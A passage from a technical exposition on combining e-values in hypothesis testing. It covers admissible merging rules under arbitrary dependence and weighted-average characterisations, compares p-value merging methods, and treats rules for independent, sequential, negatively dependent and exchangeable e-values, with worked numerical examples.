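The average is admissible, meaning that no valid rule gives at least as much everywhere and more somewhere. Suppose another rule gives at least the average everywhere and gives 2.5 for the inputs 4 and 0, where the average is 2. Consider two bets that pay 4 and 0 respectively with probability 1/4, and 0 and 4/3 with probability 3/4. Each bet has expectation 1, so both are e-variables, and their average has expectation 1. The other rule's expectation is at least 2.5/4 + (2/3)(3/4) = 1.125, so it is not valid.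 The same argument works wherever any such rule exceeds the average, because there are always e-variables with expectation 1 that take those input values with positive probability.

Admissibility alone doesn't show that the average is the best choice, because many rules could be admissible, each better for some inputs and worse for others.

### Rules that treat all e-values alike

A merging rule is symmetric if the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a valid symmetric rule gives more than 1, the average gives at least as much. They call this essential domination because it compares rules only where their output is evidence against the null.

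The proof uses a random shuffle of the inputs. Suppose a symmetric rule gives 6 for the e-values 12, 3 and 0, whose average is 5. Let three variables all equal 0 with probability 4/5, and otherwise take the values 12, 3 and 0 in a uniformly random order. Each variable has expectation 1/5 × 5 = 1, so all three are e-variables. Because the rule is symmetric, it gives 6 for every order. Its expectation is therefore at least 6/5, which exceeds 1, so the rule is not valid.

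For any inputs, let *a* be their average or 1, whichever is larger, and let *b* be the output of a symmetric rule. Suppose the e-values are these inputs in random order with probability 1/*a*, and all 0 otherwise. Each e-value then has expectation at most 1. The rule outputs *b* whatever the order, so its expected output is at least *b*/*a*. If the rule is valid, its expected output is at most 1, so *b* can't exceed *a*.

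Many familiar formulas scale with their inputs, so doubling every e-value doubles the result. If such a rule is also valid and symmetric, its result never exceeds the average. This follows from scaling the inputs up until the output exceeds 1, applying the theorem, and scaling back down. The geometric mean is one such rule, and converting e-values to bits and averaging them amounts to computing it.

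| Rule | Result for 16, 4 and 1 | Valid under arbitrary dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 64 | No |
| Average | 7 | Yes |
| Median | 4 | No |
| Geometric mean | 4 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 2.3 | Yes |
| Smallest value | 1 | Yes |

The median of dependent e-values is not always a valid e-value, even though it can be well below the average. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, three e-values are 6, 6 and 0 in random order with probability 1/4, and are all 0 otherwise. Each has expectation 1. In the first case the median is 6 and the average is 4, so the median has expectation 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

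Some symmetric rules do exceed the average when the evidence is weak. Skeptic could keep half of his dollar in his pocket and divide the other half equally among the tickets. For e-values of 0.2 and 0.4 he ends with 0.65, against an average of 0.3. For e-values of 10 and 6 he ends with 4.5, against 8. Vovk and Wang prove that every valid symmetric rule is at or below one of the form

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e_1+\dots+e_K}{K}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

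where λ is the share kept in the pocket. All of these rules are admissible, and none dominates another. Except at λ = 1, they also carry the same information, because anyone who knows λ can recover the average from the result.

### Removing the symmetry

An analyst may have good reason to treat her e-values differently, for instance if one comes from a large trial and another from a pilot study. Weighted averages are the natural rules for this, and the obvious conjecture was that nothing else could beat them. Vovk and Wang's methods did not prove it. The proof came from Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*: a rule is admissible if and only if

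$$F(e_1,\dots,e_K) = w_0 + w_1e_1 + \dots + w_Ke_K,$$

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The weight *w*₀ belongs to the constant 1, the money in Skeptic's pocket. Every valid rule, symmetric or not, is at or below a rule of this kind.

The theorem also limits how a single e-value can be transformed. For example, an analyst cannot improve an e-value by leaving 4 alone and raising 0 to 0.1. A bet that pays 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing has expectation 1, but the transformed bet has expectation 1.075. Wang shows that any valid transformation must lie on or below some straight line through the point (1, 1) with a slope between 0 and 1. If a transformation were not on or below any of these lines, it would exceed one of them both at some value below 1 and at some value above 1. A bet with just those two outcomes, weighted to have expectation 1, would then have a transformed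 expectation above 1.

With several e-values, the difficulty is that the rule must be valid for every form of dependence at once. Wang deals with it by optimal transport, the theory of how best to match up the contents of two or more distributions. Fix the distribution of each e-value separately and ask which form of dependence makes the expectation of *F* largest. The duality theorem of optimal transport says that

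$$\sup_{\text{dependence}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(E_1,\dots,E_K)\big] \;=\; \inf_{\phi_1+\dots+\phi_K \,\ge\, F}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_k(E_k)\big].$$

Each φₖ on the right is a function of one e-value, and their sum must be at least *F* everywhere. Dependence between the e-values does not affect the expectation of this sum. If *F* is valid, the left side is at most 1, and there are functions φₖ whose expectations sum to 1 or barely more.

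These functions could still change with the distributions of the e-values. Wang uses a minimax theorem, which allows the two optimizations to change places, to find one set of functions that serves for all distributions up to a small error. The result for a single e-value then puts a straight line above each φₖ, and the *K* lines add up to a weighted average with a constant. (The argument first assumes that the e-values are bounded, then lets the bound grow and the error shrink to zero.)

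Wang notes that the theorem also covers ordinary tests. A test that rejects a true null at most 5% of the time becomes an e-value if rejection counts as 20 and non-rejection as 0. If three of five such tests reject, the equal-weight average is 12, which corresponds to rejecting the null with probability 12/20, or 3/5. The combined test still rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. Weighted averages are again the only admissible rules for combining such tests.

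The theorem also supports an existing practice. The knockoffs method for selecting relevant variables relies on random numbers, so two runs on the same data can disagree. Wang mentions that Ren and Barber average e-values from repeated runs to remove this randomness.

### A short geometric proof

*A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) proves the same theorem without optimal transport. For two e-values, *F* can be drawn as a surface above a floor whose coordinates are the e-values. The point (1, 1) represents two e-values that carry no evidence.

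A lottery draws one of finitely many points on the floor, with probabilities chosen so that the points average to (1, 1). For example, it could draw (2, 0) or (0, 2) with probability 1/2 each. The two coordinates of the drawn point are e-variables, since each has expectation 1. If *F* is valid, its expected height at the drawn point is therefore at most 1.

**The envelope.** For any point *u* on the floor, let *F̂*(*u*) be the least upper bound of the expected height of *F* over all lotteries whose points average to *u*. This function, the concave envelope of *F*, is like a sheet stretched tightly over the surface. It is never below *F*, because one of the lotteries draws *u* every time. At (1, 1) its height is at most 1, by the previous step. It is also concave (it never dips below a straight line between two of its points), because a lottery over two lotteries is itself a lottery.

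**The plane.** The region under a concave surface is convex, so it has no dents. The vertical ray that starts just above height 1 over the point (1, 1) does not touch this region. A standard theorem says that a plane can separate two convex sets that do not meet. The separating plane cannot be vertical, because the floor extends in every direction from (1, 1) and a vertical plane would have floor on both sides. So the plane slopes over the floor and stays on or above *F̂*, and hence on or above *F*. For *K* e-values this gives

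$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K) \le 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(u_k - 1).$$

We still need to show that the slopes *w*ₖ are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. *F* is never negative, so the plane never drops below zero. This rules out negative slopes, because e-values can be arbitrarily large and a negative slope would eventually take the plane below zero. When all the e-values are 0, the plane's height is 1 minus the sum of the slopes, so the slopes sum to at most 1. The remainder is the weight on the constant 1, which makes the right side a weighted average.

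By the same argument, if no weighted average dominates a rule, then the rule's envelope at (1, 1) exceeds 1. The rule is therefore invalid, because its expectation exceeds 1 over some lottery with finitely many outcomes. The root mean square, for instance, gives √2 for both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its expectation is about 1.41 when those two outcomes are equally likely.

Clerico never assumes that the output rises with the inputs, as Wang's proof does. Non-monotone rules, such as the bettor's policy of stopping at 20, are useful for sequential e-values. Under arbitrary dependence they offer nothing new, since a weighted average dominates every one of them. (Clerico acknowledges the use of ChatGPT and Gemini in exploring proof ideas, and checked the results independently.)

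### The strongest item sets the limit

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no valid rule can give more than the largest e-value, or more than 1 if all the e-values are below 1. Wang proves this limit directly before using duality.

If the e-values may be dependent in any way, a valid rule cannot output more than the largest of them, or more than 1 if none exceeds 1. Suppose a rule turns the e-values 3, 2 and 2 into 4. Take three bets that pay 3, 2 and 2 together with probability 1/3 and otherwise all pay nothing. Their expectations are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, so all three are e-variables. The rule outputs 4 with probability 1/3, so its expectation is at least 4/3 and it is not valid. The same argument rules out any output above the largest e-value *m* when *m* exceeds 1, using bets that pay with probability 1/*m*. If no e-value exceeds 1, the numbers are e-variables when treated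 as constants, so a valid rule must output at most 1.

Without knowledge of the dependence, weak pieces of evidence cannot add up to strong evidence. Ten independent e-values of 3 multiply to 59,049, or nearly 16 bits. If the analyst knows nothing about their dependence, no valid rule can give more than 3, or 1.6 bits, even with a thousand such e-values. This is because they could all be reports of the same event, which had probability 1/3 under the null, and the combined evidence would then be only 3.

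Because of this limit, an analyst who rejects the null when the combined e-value reaches 20 needs at least one e-value of 20 or more, whatever valid rule she uses to combine them. If she averages five e-values with equal weights and four are 0, the fifth must reach 100. A later section measures how much evidence she gives up in typical cases, which depends on how the e-values vary.

These limits apply to rules whose only inputs are the e-values. An analyst who has the data and a model of their dependence can do much better. In the earlier example of ten studies that each observed exactly 1, every study's Bayes factor was 0.91, so no valid merging rule gives more than 1, but the Bayes factor from the pooled data was 28.

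### Choosing the weights, and why not report the maximum

The one-line proof treats the weights as constants, so the analyst must fix them before she sees the e-values. She may base them on sample sizes, design quality or her guess about which study is most likely to detect an effect. She may also draw them at random, as long as the draw is independent of the e-values.

The choice of weights can change the result. Suppose an analyst has five reports, four describing the same study and the fifth describing another. The first four each give an e-value of 10, and the fifth gives 40. Weighting the reports equally yields 16. If she had decided beforehand to give each study half the weight, the result would be 25. Both are valid e-values, but if she tries both weightings and reports the larger result, it is not guaranteed to be valid.

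The extreme case is to put all the weight on whichever e-value turns out largest, which means reporting the maximum. Suppose a raffle has *K* tickets, each equally likely to be the single winner, and the winner pays *K* dollars. Each ticket's expected payment is 1 dollar, so each payment is an e-variable. But the largest payment is always *K*. With 20 tickets, reporting only the largest payment gives a claimed e-value of 20 every time, even though the null is true.

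The tickets in a raffle are strongly dependent, but the maximum can also be invalid when the e-values are independent. If five independent bets each pay 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, at least one pays out about 41% of the time, so the maximum has expectation 4.1. Wang points out that the maximum is valid if the e-values are certain to be identical copies, but it then equals every weighted average of them and so offers no advantage over averaging.

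The maximum of *K* e-values becomes valid when divided by *K*. The largest e-value cannot exceed the sum of them all, so the maximum divided by *K* cannot exceed the average, which is valid. This also means it is never better than the average. For e-values of 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0, it gives 4 and the average gives 10. The two are equal only if every e-value but the largest is 0.

### P-values are harder to merge

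Vovk and Wang observe in their paper on sequential e-values that the situation is reversed for p-values, which are easy to merge when they are independent. The analyst picks any test statistic, such as the product of the p-values in Fisher's method, and computes how often *K* independent uniform random numbers would give a value at least as extreme. Every valid rule for independent p-values arises this way. For p-values under arbitrary dependence, nobody has found a description of all the admissible rules as short as the one for e-values.

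The plain average of two p-values is not always a valid p-value. A p-value is valid if, under the null, it is at most ε with probability at most ε, for every ε between 0 and 1. Let the first p-value be uniform between 0 and 1. When it is at most 0.1, let the second be 0.1 minus the first, and otherwise let the two be equal. The second p-value is then also uniform. But the average is 0.05 whenever the first p-value is at most 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. A valid p-value would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

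Twice the average of several p-values is a valid p-value. For two p-values this is their sum, but twice the smaller one is also valid and never larger. This is the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest of *K* p-values by *K*. The rule is admissible for p-values, but the average dominates its e-value counterpart, which divides the largest e-value by *K*.

Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, compare many such rules. Rüger's rule takes the *k*-th smallest p-value and multiplies it by *K*/*k*, where the analyst fixes *k* in advance. Hommel's rule takes the smallest result over all *k* and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, about 2.28 for five p-values. All of these are valid under any dependence. Which of them gives the strongest evidence depends on the p-values:

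| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Rüger, *k* = 3 | Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 0.001, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.011 |

Hommel's rule without its multiplier is Simes's rule, which is valid for independent p-values. Vovk and colleagues prove that no symmetric rule valid under arbitrary dependence can give a smaller p-value than Simes's rule. But Simes's rule is not itself valid under arbitrary dependence, so no single valid rule matches it everywhere. For e-values, no valid symmetric rule can give a larger value than the average wherever the average exceeds 1, and the average is itself valid under arbitrary dependence.

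Hommel's rule is not admissible for four or more p-values. Vovk and colleagues construct a rule that strictly dominates it and improves on it substantially in their simulations. The new rule is admissible when the number of p-values is not prime, but not always when it is prime. For e-values, admissibility does not depend on whether their number is prime.

Vovk and colleagues argue against simply assuming independence, because a p-value that relies on it in effect tests two claims together, the null and the independence. A small value may only mean that the studies were dependent. The analyst usually has just one set of p-values, so she cannot tell which claim failed.

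Their solution to the merging problem goes through e-values. A calibrator is a decreasing function *f* that turns any p-value into an e-value. A decreasing, nonnegative function does this exactly when its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One example is *f*(*p*) = 1/(2√*p*), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. Vovk and colleagues study merging rules that scale with their inputs, so that halving every p-value halves the result. They prove that for every admissible rule of this kind there are weights *w*ₖ and calibrators *f*ₖ, equal to zero above 1, such that the merged p-value is at most ε exactly when

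$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{f_k(p_k/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each fraction on the left is an e-value, because dividing the p-value by ε multiplies the integral by ε, and dividing the result by ε restores it. The left side is thus a weighted average of e-values, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε under the null.

The Bonferroni rule is an example. With five p-values and a level of 5%, each p-value of 0.01 or less becomes an e-value of 100, and every other p-value becomes 0. Under the null, each e-value equals 100 with probability at most 1/100. Bonferroni rejects when at least one p-value is 0.01 or less, which is exactly when the average of the five e-values reaches 20. For Rüger's rule with *k* = 3, each p-value of 0.03 or less becomes an e-value of 33.3, and the average reaches 20 when at least three p-values are 0.03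 or less.

Another way to get a valid p-value is to convert every p-value with one fixed calibrator, average the results and take the reciprocal. But Vovk and colleagues note that this simpler procedure is generally not admissible. The admissible rules in their theorem rescale the conversion for each level ε, which a single fixed calibrator cannot do.

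## What can be done when something is known about the dependence?

An analyst who merges reports usually knows something about how they are related, even if she can't call them all independent. In an earlier example, four of five reports described one study, each with an e-value of 10, and the fifth described another study, with an e-value of 40. If the two studies used different patients and different instruments, averaging the five reports to get 16, or the two studies to get 25, ignores what she knows. Several rules lie between the average and the product, and each needs its own assumption about the dependence. The assumption has to hold only under the null.

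### The grouped rule

She can sort the e-values into groups that are independent of one another, average within each group and multiply the averages. With weights that sum to 1 inside each group, the result is

$$\prod_{\text{groups } g}\Big(\sum_{k\in g} w_kE_k\Big).$$

By linearity of expectation, each group's average is an e-value no matter how its members depend on one another. Each average uses only its own group's e-values, so the averages are independent, which makes their product an e-value too. In the example, the rule gives 10 × 40 = 400, or 8.6 bits. Multiplying all five reports would have given 400,000.

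The groups may also arrive in order. Their averages can be multiplied if each e-value has expectation at most 1 given everything in the earlier groups, because each group's average then has the same property and the martingale argument applies. For example, researchers at a second laboratory might read the first laboratory's results, run a new experiment and analyse it in three ways. The three analyses share data, so the researchers average the resulting e-values, but they may multiply that average by the first laboratory's e-value.

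What if she gets the groups wrong? Putting independent items in one group only costs evidence: with half the weight on each study, the 400 falls to 25, which is still valid. Separating dependent items destroys validity. Suppose there are two groups of two reports, and one result *X* has slipped into both, next to independent reports *Y* and *Z*. If all three average exactly 1 under the null, then

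$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{X+Y}{2}\cdot\frac{X+Z}{2}\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]+3}{4}.$$

For an *X* that is 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, this comes to 3.25. If *X* is instead *M* with probability 1/*M* and otherwise 0, it comes to (*M* + 3)/4, which grows without bound as *M* increases. A single source shared by two groups is enough to cause this, so an analyst who doubts that two groups are independent should merge them.

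She must also choose the grouping before she sees the e-values. Suppose two independent e-values each equal 2 with probability 1/2 under the null, and 0 otherwise. If she reports the larger of their product and their average, she gets 4 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/2, so the expectation is 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

Sometimes e-values are independent within each group but may be dependent between groups. For example, two laboratories might each analyse the same three independent experiments, with one obtaining e-values of 2, 3 and 4 and the other 3, 3 and 2. An analyst can multiply the e-values within each laboratory and average the products, 24 and 18, to get 21. She can also average the two e-values for each experiment and multiply the averages, which gives 2.5 × 3 × 3 = 22.5. Both methods are valid if she chooses between them in advance.

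### Averages of products

Multiplying within sets and averaging over the sets works even when the sets overlap. Vovk and Wang take all sets of *n* e-values out of *K*:

$$U_n = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{n}}\sum_{|A|=n}\;\prod_{k\in A}E_k.$$

*U*₁ is the average of the e-values and *U*ₖ, with *n* = *K*, is their product. Statisticians call averages of this form U-statistics. In betting terms, Skeptic splits his dollar equally among all sets of *n* tickets and stakes each share on the tickets of its set in succession. For e-values of 16, 4 and 0, the average is 6.7 and the product is 0, but *U*₂ is 21.3 because only two of the three pairs include the 0.

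*U*₂ needs only pairwise independence. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent, their product has expectation at most 1, regardless of the other e-values. Averaging such products over all pairs keeps the expectation at most 1, however the products depend on each other. More generally, *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) uses *U*ₘ when every *m* of the e-values are jointly independent.

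Pairwise independence does not guarantee that the product of three or more e-values is valid. Toss two fair coins. Let *E*₁ be 2 if the first lands heads, *E*₂ be 2 if the second does, and *E*₃ be 2 if the coins match, with each of them 0 otherwise. Any two of these are independent, but if both coins land heads, all three equal 2. Their product is therefore 8 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its expectation is 2 and it is not valid. *U*₂, the average of the pairwise products, is 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its expectation is 1 and it is valid.

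If pairs are positively correlated under the null, *U*₂ is not a valid e-value either, but its expectation exceeds 1 by much less than the product's. For the log-normal e-values in the earlier table, with *s* = 1 and correlation 0.3, the null expectation of *U*₂ is 1.35 however many e-values there are, compared with 730,000 for the product of ten.

Analysts can also take a weighted average of these rules, called a mixture, with weights fixed beforehand. Dubey and Huo do this for a trial that gives one drug to ten groups of patients with different diseases, up to 31 patients in each. The null response rate is 5% and the alternative is 25%, so each response multiplies its group's likelihood ratio by five. The plain average grows about as fast as any rule could if only one disease responds, and the product does if all ten respond. Because nobody knows beforehand how many will respond, they give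 positive weight to the product over every nonempty subset of groups. If *l* diseases respond, the logarithm of this mixture eventually grows *l* times as fast as the logarithm of one responding group's likelihood ratio.

Vovk and Wang show that the *U*ₙ and their mixtures are admissible for independent e-values, and that they stay valid for sequential ones. But they are not the only admissible rules for independent e-values. Another is

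$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{e_1}{1+e_1}+\frac{e_2}{1+e_2}\Big)(1+e_1e_2).$$

One combining rule averages the outcomes of two bettors. The first stakes everything on the first e-value, then bets a fraction *e*₁/(1 + *e*₁) of his resulting wealth on the second, so he bets a larger fraction when *e*₁ is larger. The other does the same in the opposite order. No theorem characterizes the admissible rules here as simply as the one for arbitrary dependence does.

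### Partial bets

Under the fortune update for sequential e-values, a bettor could hold back part of his money on every bet. If he stakes the same fraction λ each time, he ends with

$$M(\lambda) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\lambda+\lambda E_k\big), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

Each factor is a weighted average of 1 and an e-value, so it is itself an e-value, and the factors are independent or sequential if the *E*ₖ are. Their product is therefore valid by the earlier proofs. With e-values of 10, 10 and 0 and λ = 1/2, the bettor ends with 5.5 × 5.5 × 0.5, or about 15. The product of the e-values themselves is 0, and their average is 6.7.

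Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$M(\lambda)=\sum_{n=0}^{K}\binom{K}{n}\lambda^n(1-\lambda)^{K-n}\,U_n, \qquad U_0=1.$$

A partial bet is thus a mixture of the *U*ₙ with binomial weights, as if each e-value were included independently with probability λ. Dubey and Huo's default mixture equals 2*M*(λ) − 1 with λ = 1 − 2^(−1/*K*), which is about 0.07 for ten groups.

Under positive dependence, small stakes slow the rise of *M*(λ)'s null expectation above 1 but do not prevent it. For two e-values with expectation 1, the null expectation of *M*(λ) is 1 plus λ² times their covariance. If every e-value is a copy of one bet that pays 10 with probability 1/10, and λ is 0.1, then the null expectation of *M*(λ) is about 3 for five copies and about 38,000 for twenty.

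**Choosing λ afterwards.** The best λ depends on data that the bettor hasn't seen. Choosing it in hindsight looks like the same offence as reporting the maximum. Yet Ming, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Optimized combination of independent or simultaneous e-values*, prove that for independent e-values

$$P\Big(\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}M(\lambda)\ge t\Big)\le\frac1t \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

An analyst can therefore try every λ on the data, reject the null when the best result reaches 20, and still reject a true null at most 5% of the time. The theorem confirms a conjecture that Wang and Zhao made in 2003 for identically distributed data.

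The tuned number is not an e-value. Consider again two independent bets that each pay 2 or 0 with equal chances. If both pay, the best λ is 1 and the result is 4. Otherwise, the best λ is 0 and the result is 1. The expectation is therefore 1.75, above the limit of 1 for an e-value, even though the probability of reaching 4 is exactly the permitted 1/4. She can use the tuned number to run a test, but if she multiplies it by another e-value or averages it with one, the result may not be valid.

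The proof follows the numbers *U*₀, *U*₁, …, *U*ₖ in order and stops at the first one that reaches *t*. The step from *U*ₙ to *U*ₙ₊₁ is a positive constant times a sum of terms of the form

$$(E_i-1)\times(\text{sum of all products of } n \text{ other e-values}).$$

When all the e-values except *E*ᵢ are held fixed, the second factor is a constant and *E*ᵢ − 1 averages at most 0. The walk continues only if no earlier *U* has reached *t*, which is more likely when *E*ᵢ is small, so restricting to those cases can't raise the average above 0. No step therefore raises the expectation. The stopped value has expectation at most *U*₀ = 1, and it is at least *t* whenever any *U*ₙ reaches *t*, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 1/*t*. Since *M*(λ) is a weighted average of the *U*ₙ, it never exceeds the largest of them, and the same bound applies to it.

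This shows that the largest *U*ₙ is an even better test statistic, and Ming and colleagues recommend it when there are few enough e-values to compute it. For e-values of 30, 4 and 0.1, the average is 11.4 and the product is 12. The best partial bet, with λ near 0.7, gives 24.4, and the largest *U*ₙ is *U*₂, at 41.1. With a rejection threshold of 20, only the last two reject. The guarantee holds when the number of e-values is fixed in advance. With a fixed λ, the analyst may also monitor the running product and stop at any time.

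**Simultaneous e-values.** The proof requires only that each e-value have expectation at most 1 given all the others, a weaker condition than independence. Ming and colleagues call such e-values simultaneous. Their example is laboratories that run experiments at the same time, each with an e-value that is valid whatever the others find. Independent e-values are simultaneous, and simultaneous e-values are sequential, so their product is also valid.

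E-values that are dependent through a common factor can still be simultaneous. Ming and colleagues prove that they are if, for each state of the factor, they are independent and each is valid. Suppose several laboratories use one batch of reagent. On a bad batch, every measurement fails and every laboratory reports an e-value of 1. On a good batch, each laboratory independently gets 2 or 0 with equal probability. The reports are dependent, since if one is 1 then all are, but they are simultaneous because on either kind of batch they are independent and each averages 1.

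Validity on average over the batches is not enough to justify multiplying e-values. If every e-value averages 1.5 on half of the batches and 0.5 on the other half, each is valid by itself, but the product of two has expectation (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25, and the product of ten has expectation 29. An analyst who claims that a common cause is harmless has to show that it never raises the expectation of the e-values above 1 under the null.

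Tuning λ after seeing the data can also break the error bound when the e-values are sequential. In Ming and colleagues' counterexample, the first e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability. After a 2, the second is always 1. After a 0, the second is 8 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 0. The pair (2, 1) gives 2 at λ = 1, and the pair (0, 8) gives about 2.3 at λ = 3/7. The tuned value therefore reaches 2 with probability 9/16, but the bound allows at most 1/2. The second e-value varies only when the first is 0, and an analyst who picks λ afterwards can exploit this.

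### Negative dependence

The covariance formula settled when the product of two dependent e-values is valid. With more than two, the covariances of the pairs are not enough, as the matching coins showed. The condition in Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, is that for all thresholds *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ

$$P(E_1>x_1,\dots,E_K>x_K)\le P(E_1>x_1)\cdots P(E_K>x_K).$$

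All the e-values exceed their thresholds together no more often than they would if they were independent. (The technical name is negative upper orthant dependence.) The proof for two e-values uses the fact that a nonnegative number *e* is the total length of the values *s* below it, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2]=\int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty P(E_1>s,\,E_2>t)\,ds\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^\infty\!\!P(E_1>s)\,ds\int_0^\infty\!\!P(E_2>t)\,dt.$$

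The right side is 𝔼[*E*₁]𝔼[*E*₂], which is at most 1. The argument works for any number of e-values. It also covers partial bets with fixed stakes, because 1 − λ + λ*E* rises with *E*. It covers averages of products over subsets too, because every subset satisfies the condition.

Such dependence arises when sources share a fixed total, so that more for one leaves less for the others. Chi and colleagues list draws without replacement from a bag of numbers, players' scores in a round-robin tournament, and measurements with the group mean subtracted. To test whether invoices overstate costs by more than 1 dollar on average, an auditor can draw invoices without replacement. If no invoice understates its cost, each drawn overstatement in dollars is an e-value against the hypothesis that the average is at most 1 dollar, and so is the product of the overstatements. If there are only two invoices,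 overstated by 1.50 and 0.50 dollars, the product is 0.75 in either order.

Negatively dependent e-values need not be sequential, so the stakes have to be constants and can't be adjusted along the way. Suppose a raffle has two tickets, one of which pays 2. The product of the payments is always 0. But a bettor who sees the first ticket lose knows that the second will win. If he stakes nothing on the first ticket, and everything on the second only when the first loses, he ends with 2 half of the time and 1 otherwise. His expectation is 1.5, so his final wealth is not an e-value.

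A large set of sources can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. For example, if every pair among ten normal measurements has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/9. In Chi and colleagues' simulations with positively correlated test statistics, *U*₂, *U*₃ and the product rejected the null very often, but these rules carry no guarantee under positive dependence. Separate reports on one question often share data, methods or authors, so an analyst should have a specific mechanism in mind before claiming negative dependence.

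### A discounted product

When dependence is positive but limited, she can pay for it. Suppose she knows a number *B* that the expectation of the product does not exceed under any distribution in the null. Then

$$\frac{E_1E_2\cdots E_K}{B}$$

has expectation at most *B*/*B* = 1, so it is an e-value. The device is old and general. Ramdas (2026), in *Anchored multiple testing*, applies it to methods that test many hypotheses at once. Some of these methods come with a known limit on how much each true null contributes, on average, to the share of false discoveries. Dividing the observed contribution by that limit turns it into an e-value.

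The difficulty is finding *B*. If the analyst knows only that each e-value is at most *M*, the smallest *B* she can justify is *M*^(*K*−1), the value for identical copies. Dividing the product by this *B* gives a number no larger than the smallest e-value, and therefore no larger than the average.

Modeling the dependence can give a larger combined e-value than averaging, though not always. For five log-normal e-values with *s* = 1 and correlation at most 0.3, the earlier formula gives *B* = 20. If all five equal 10, the discounted product is about 5,000, while the average is 10. With ten such e-values, *B* is much larger, and if all ten equal 3, the discounted product is 0.08, while the average is 3.

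She can discount other rules in the same way. *U*₂ of these ten e-values is 9, and its null expectation is at most 1.35 in this model, so dividing 9 by 1.35 gives a valid e-value of 6.7. She can also discount *U*₂ with less information, without assuming that the e-values are log-normal. If each e-value has a standard deviation of at most 2 under the null and no pair has a correlation above 0.25, then the expected product of any pair is at most 1 + 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 2, so *U*₂/2 is valid.

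When data arrive in rounds, the discount has to grow with the number of rounds. In Dubey and Huo's setting, the expected product grows by a factor ρ per round, so dividing by ρ^*t* after *t* rounds restores a martingale. For example, if two streams have a mean of 0.5 under the alternative and a correlation of 0.3, each adds about 0.18 bits per round on average when the alternative is true. Together they add 0.36 bits and the discount subtracts 0.11, which leaves 0.25, more than one stream alone provides.

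The guarantee holds only if the bound *B* is correct. If the correlation among the five log-normal e-values is really 0.5, the product's expectation is 148, and dividing by 20 leaves 7.4. An analyst who guesses *B* from past data is therefore relying on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Changing the test instead of the e-value

Some kinds of knowledge about the e-values permit a more sensitive test that still rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. They don't yield a larger valid e-value by which the analyst could multiply her odds.

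Exchangeable e-values are one case. Their joint distribution is the same in every order. Suppose a researcher splits a dataset at random, fits an alternative on one half and computes a likelihood ratio on the other, then repeats this with new splits. The resulting e-values are strongly dependent but exchangeable. Ramdas and Manole prove that for such e-values

$$P\Big(\frac{E_1+\dots+E_t}{t}\ge 20 \text{ for some } t\Big)\le\frac1{20}.$$

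The analyst may check the running average after every split and reject as soon as it reaches 20, which saves the remaining computation. Markov's inequality alone would allow her only one look. Repeated looks are valid because the running averages form a martingale when taken in reverse order. Given the average of the first *t* + 1 values, each of those values is equally likely to be the last one, so removing the last leaves the expected average unchanged. If we go through the averages in reverse order and stop at the first one that is 20 or more, the expected value of the average at which we stop is therefore at most 1.

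If the e-values aren't exchangeable, the analyst can make them so by shuffling a fixed set of them once at random, then reject if the running average ever reaches 20. For example, the e-values 30, 3, 2, 0 and 0 have an average of 7, and their running average reaches 20 only if the shuffle puts the 30 first, which happens a fifth of the time. The analyst can also draw a number *U* uniformly between 0 and 1 and reject if the average is at least 20*U*, which here has probability 7/20. Both tests are valid and more sensitive than rejecting only when the average of all the e-values is at least 20. But two analysts with identical data can reach opposite conclusions, and the guarantee against false positives no longer holds if an analyst reshuffles until she likes the outcome.

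The same inequality reduces the computation needed to test large averages of products. With 100 e-values there are 161,700 sets of three. If the e-values in every set of three are independent, the analyst can draw sets at random, keep a running average of their products and reject when it reaches 20.

**Lower thresholds.** Because Markov's inequality is loose for most e-values, the threshold of 20 is often stricter than it has to be. Blier-Wong and Wang (2024), in *Improved thresholds for e-values*, work out how far the threshold can fall when the analyst knows the shape of the e-value's distribution under the null:

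| What is known under the null | Threshold, 5% level | Threshold, 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1,000 |
| Density decreasing, or with a single peak | 10 | 500 |
| Density of log *E* symmetric with a single peak | 7.49 | 368 |
| *E* log-normal | 3.87 | 118 |

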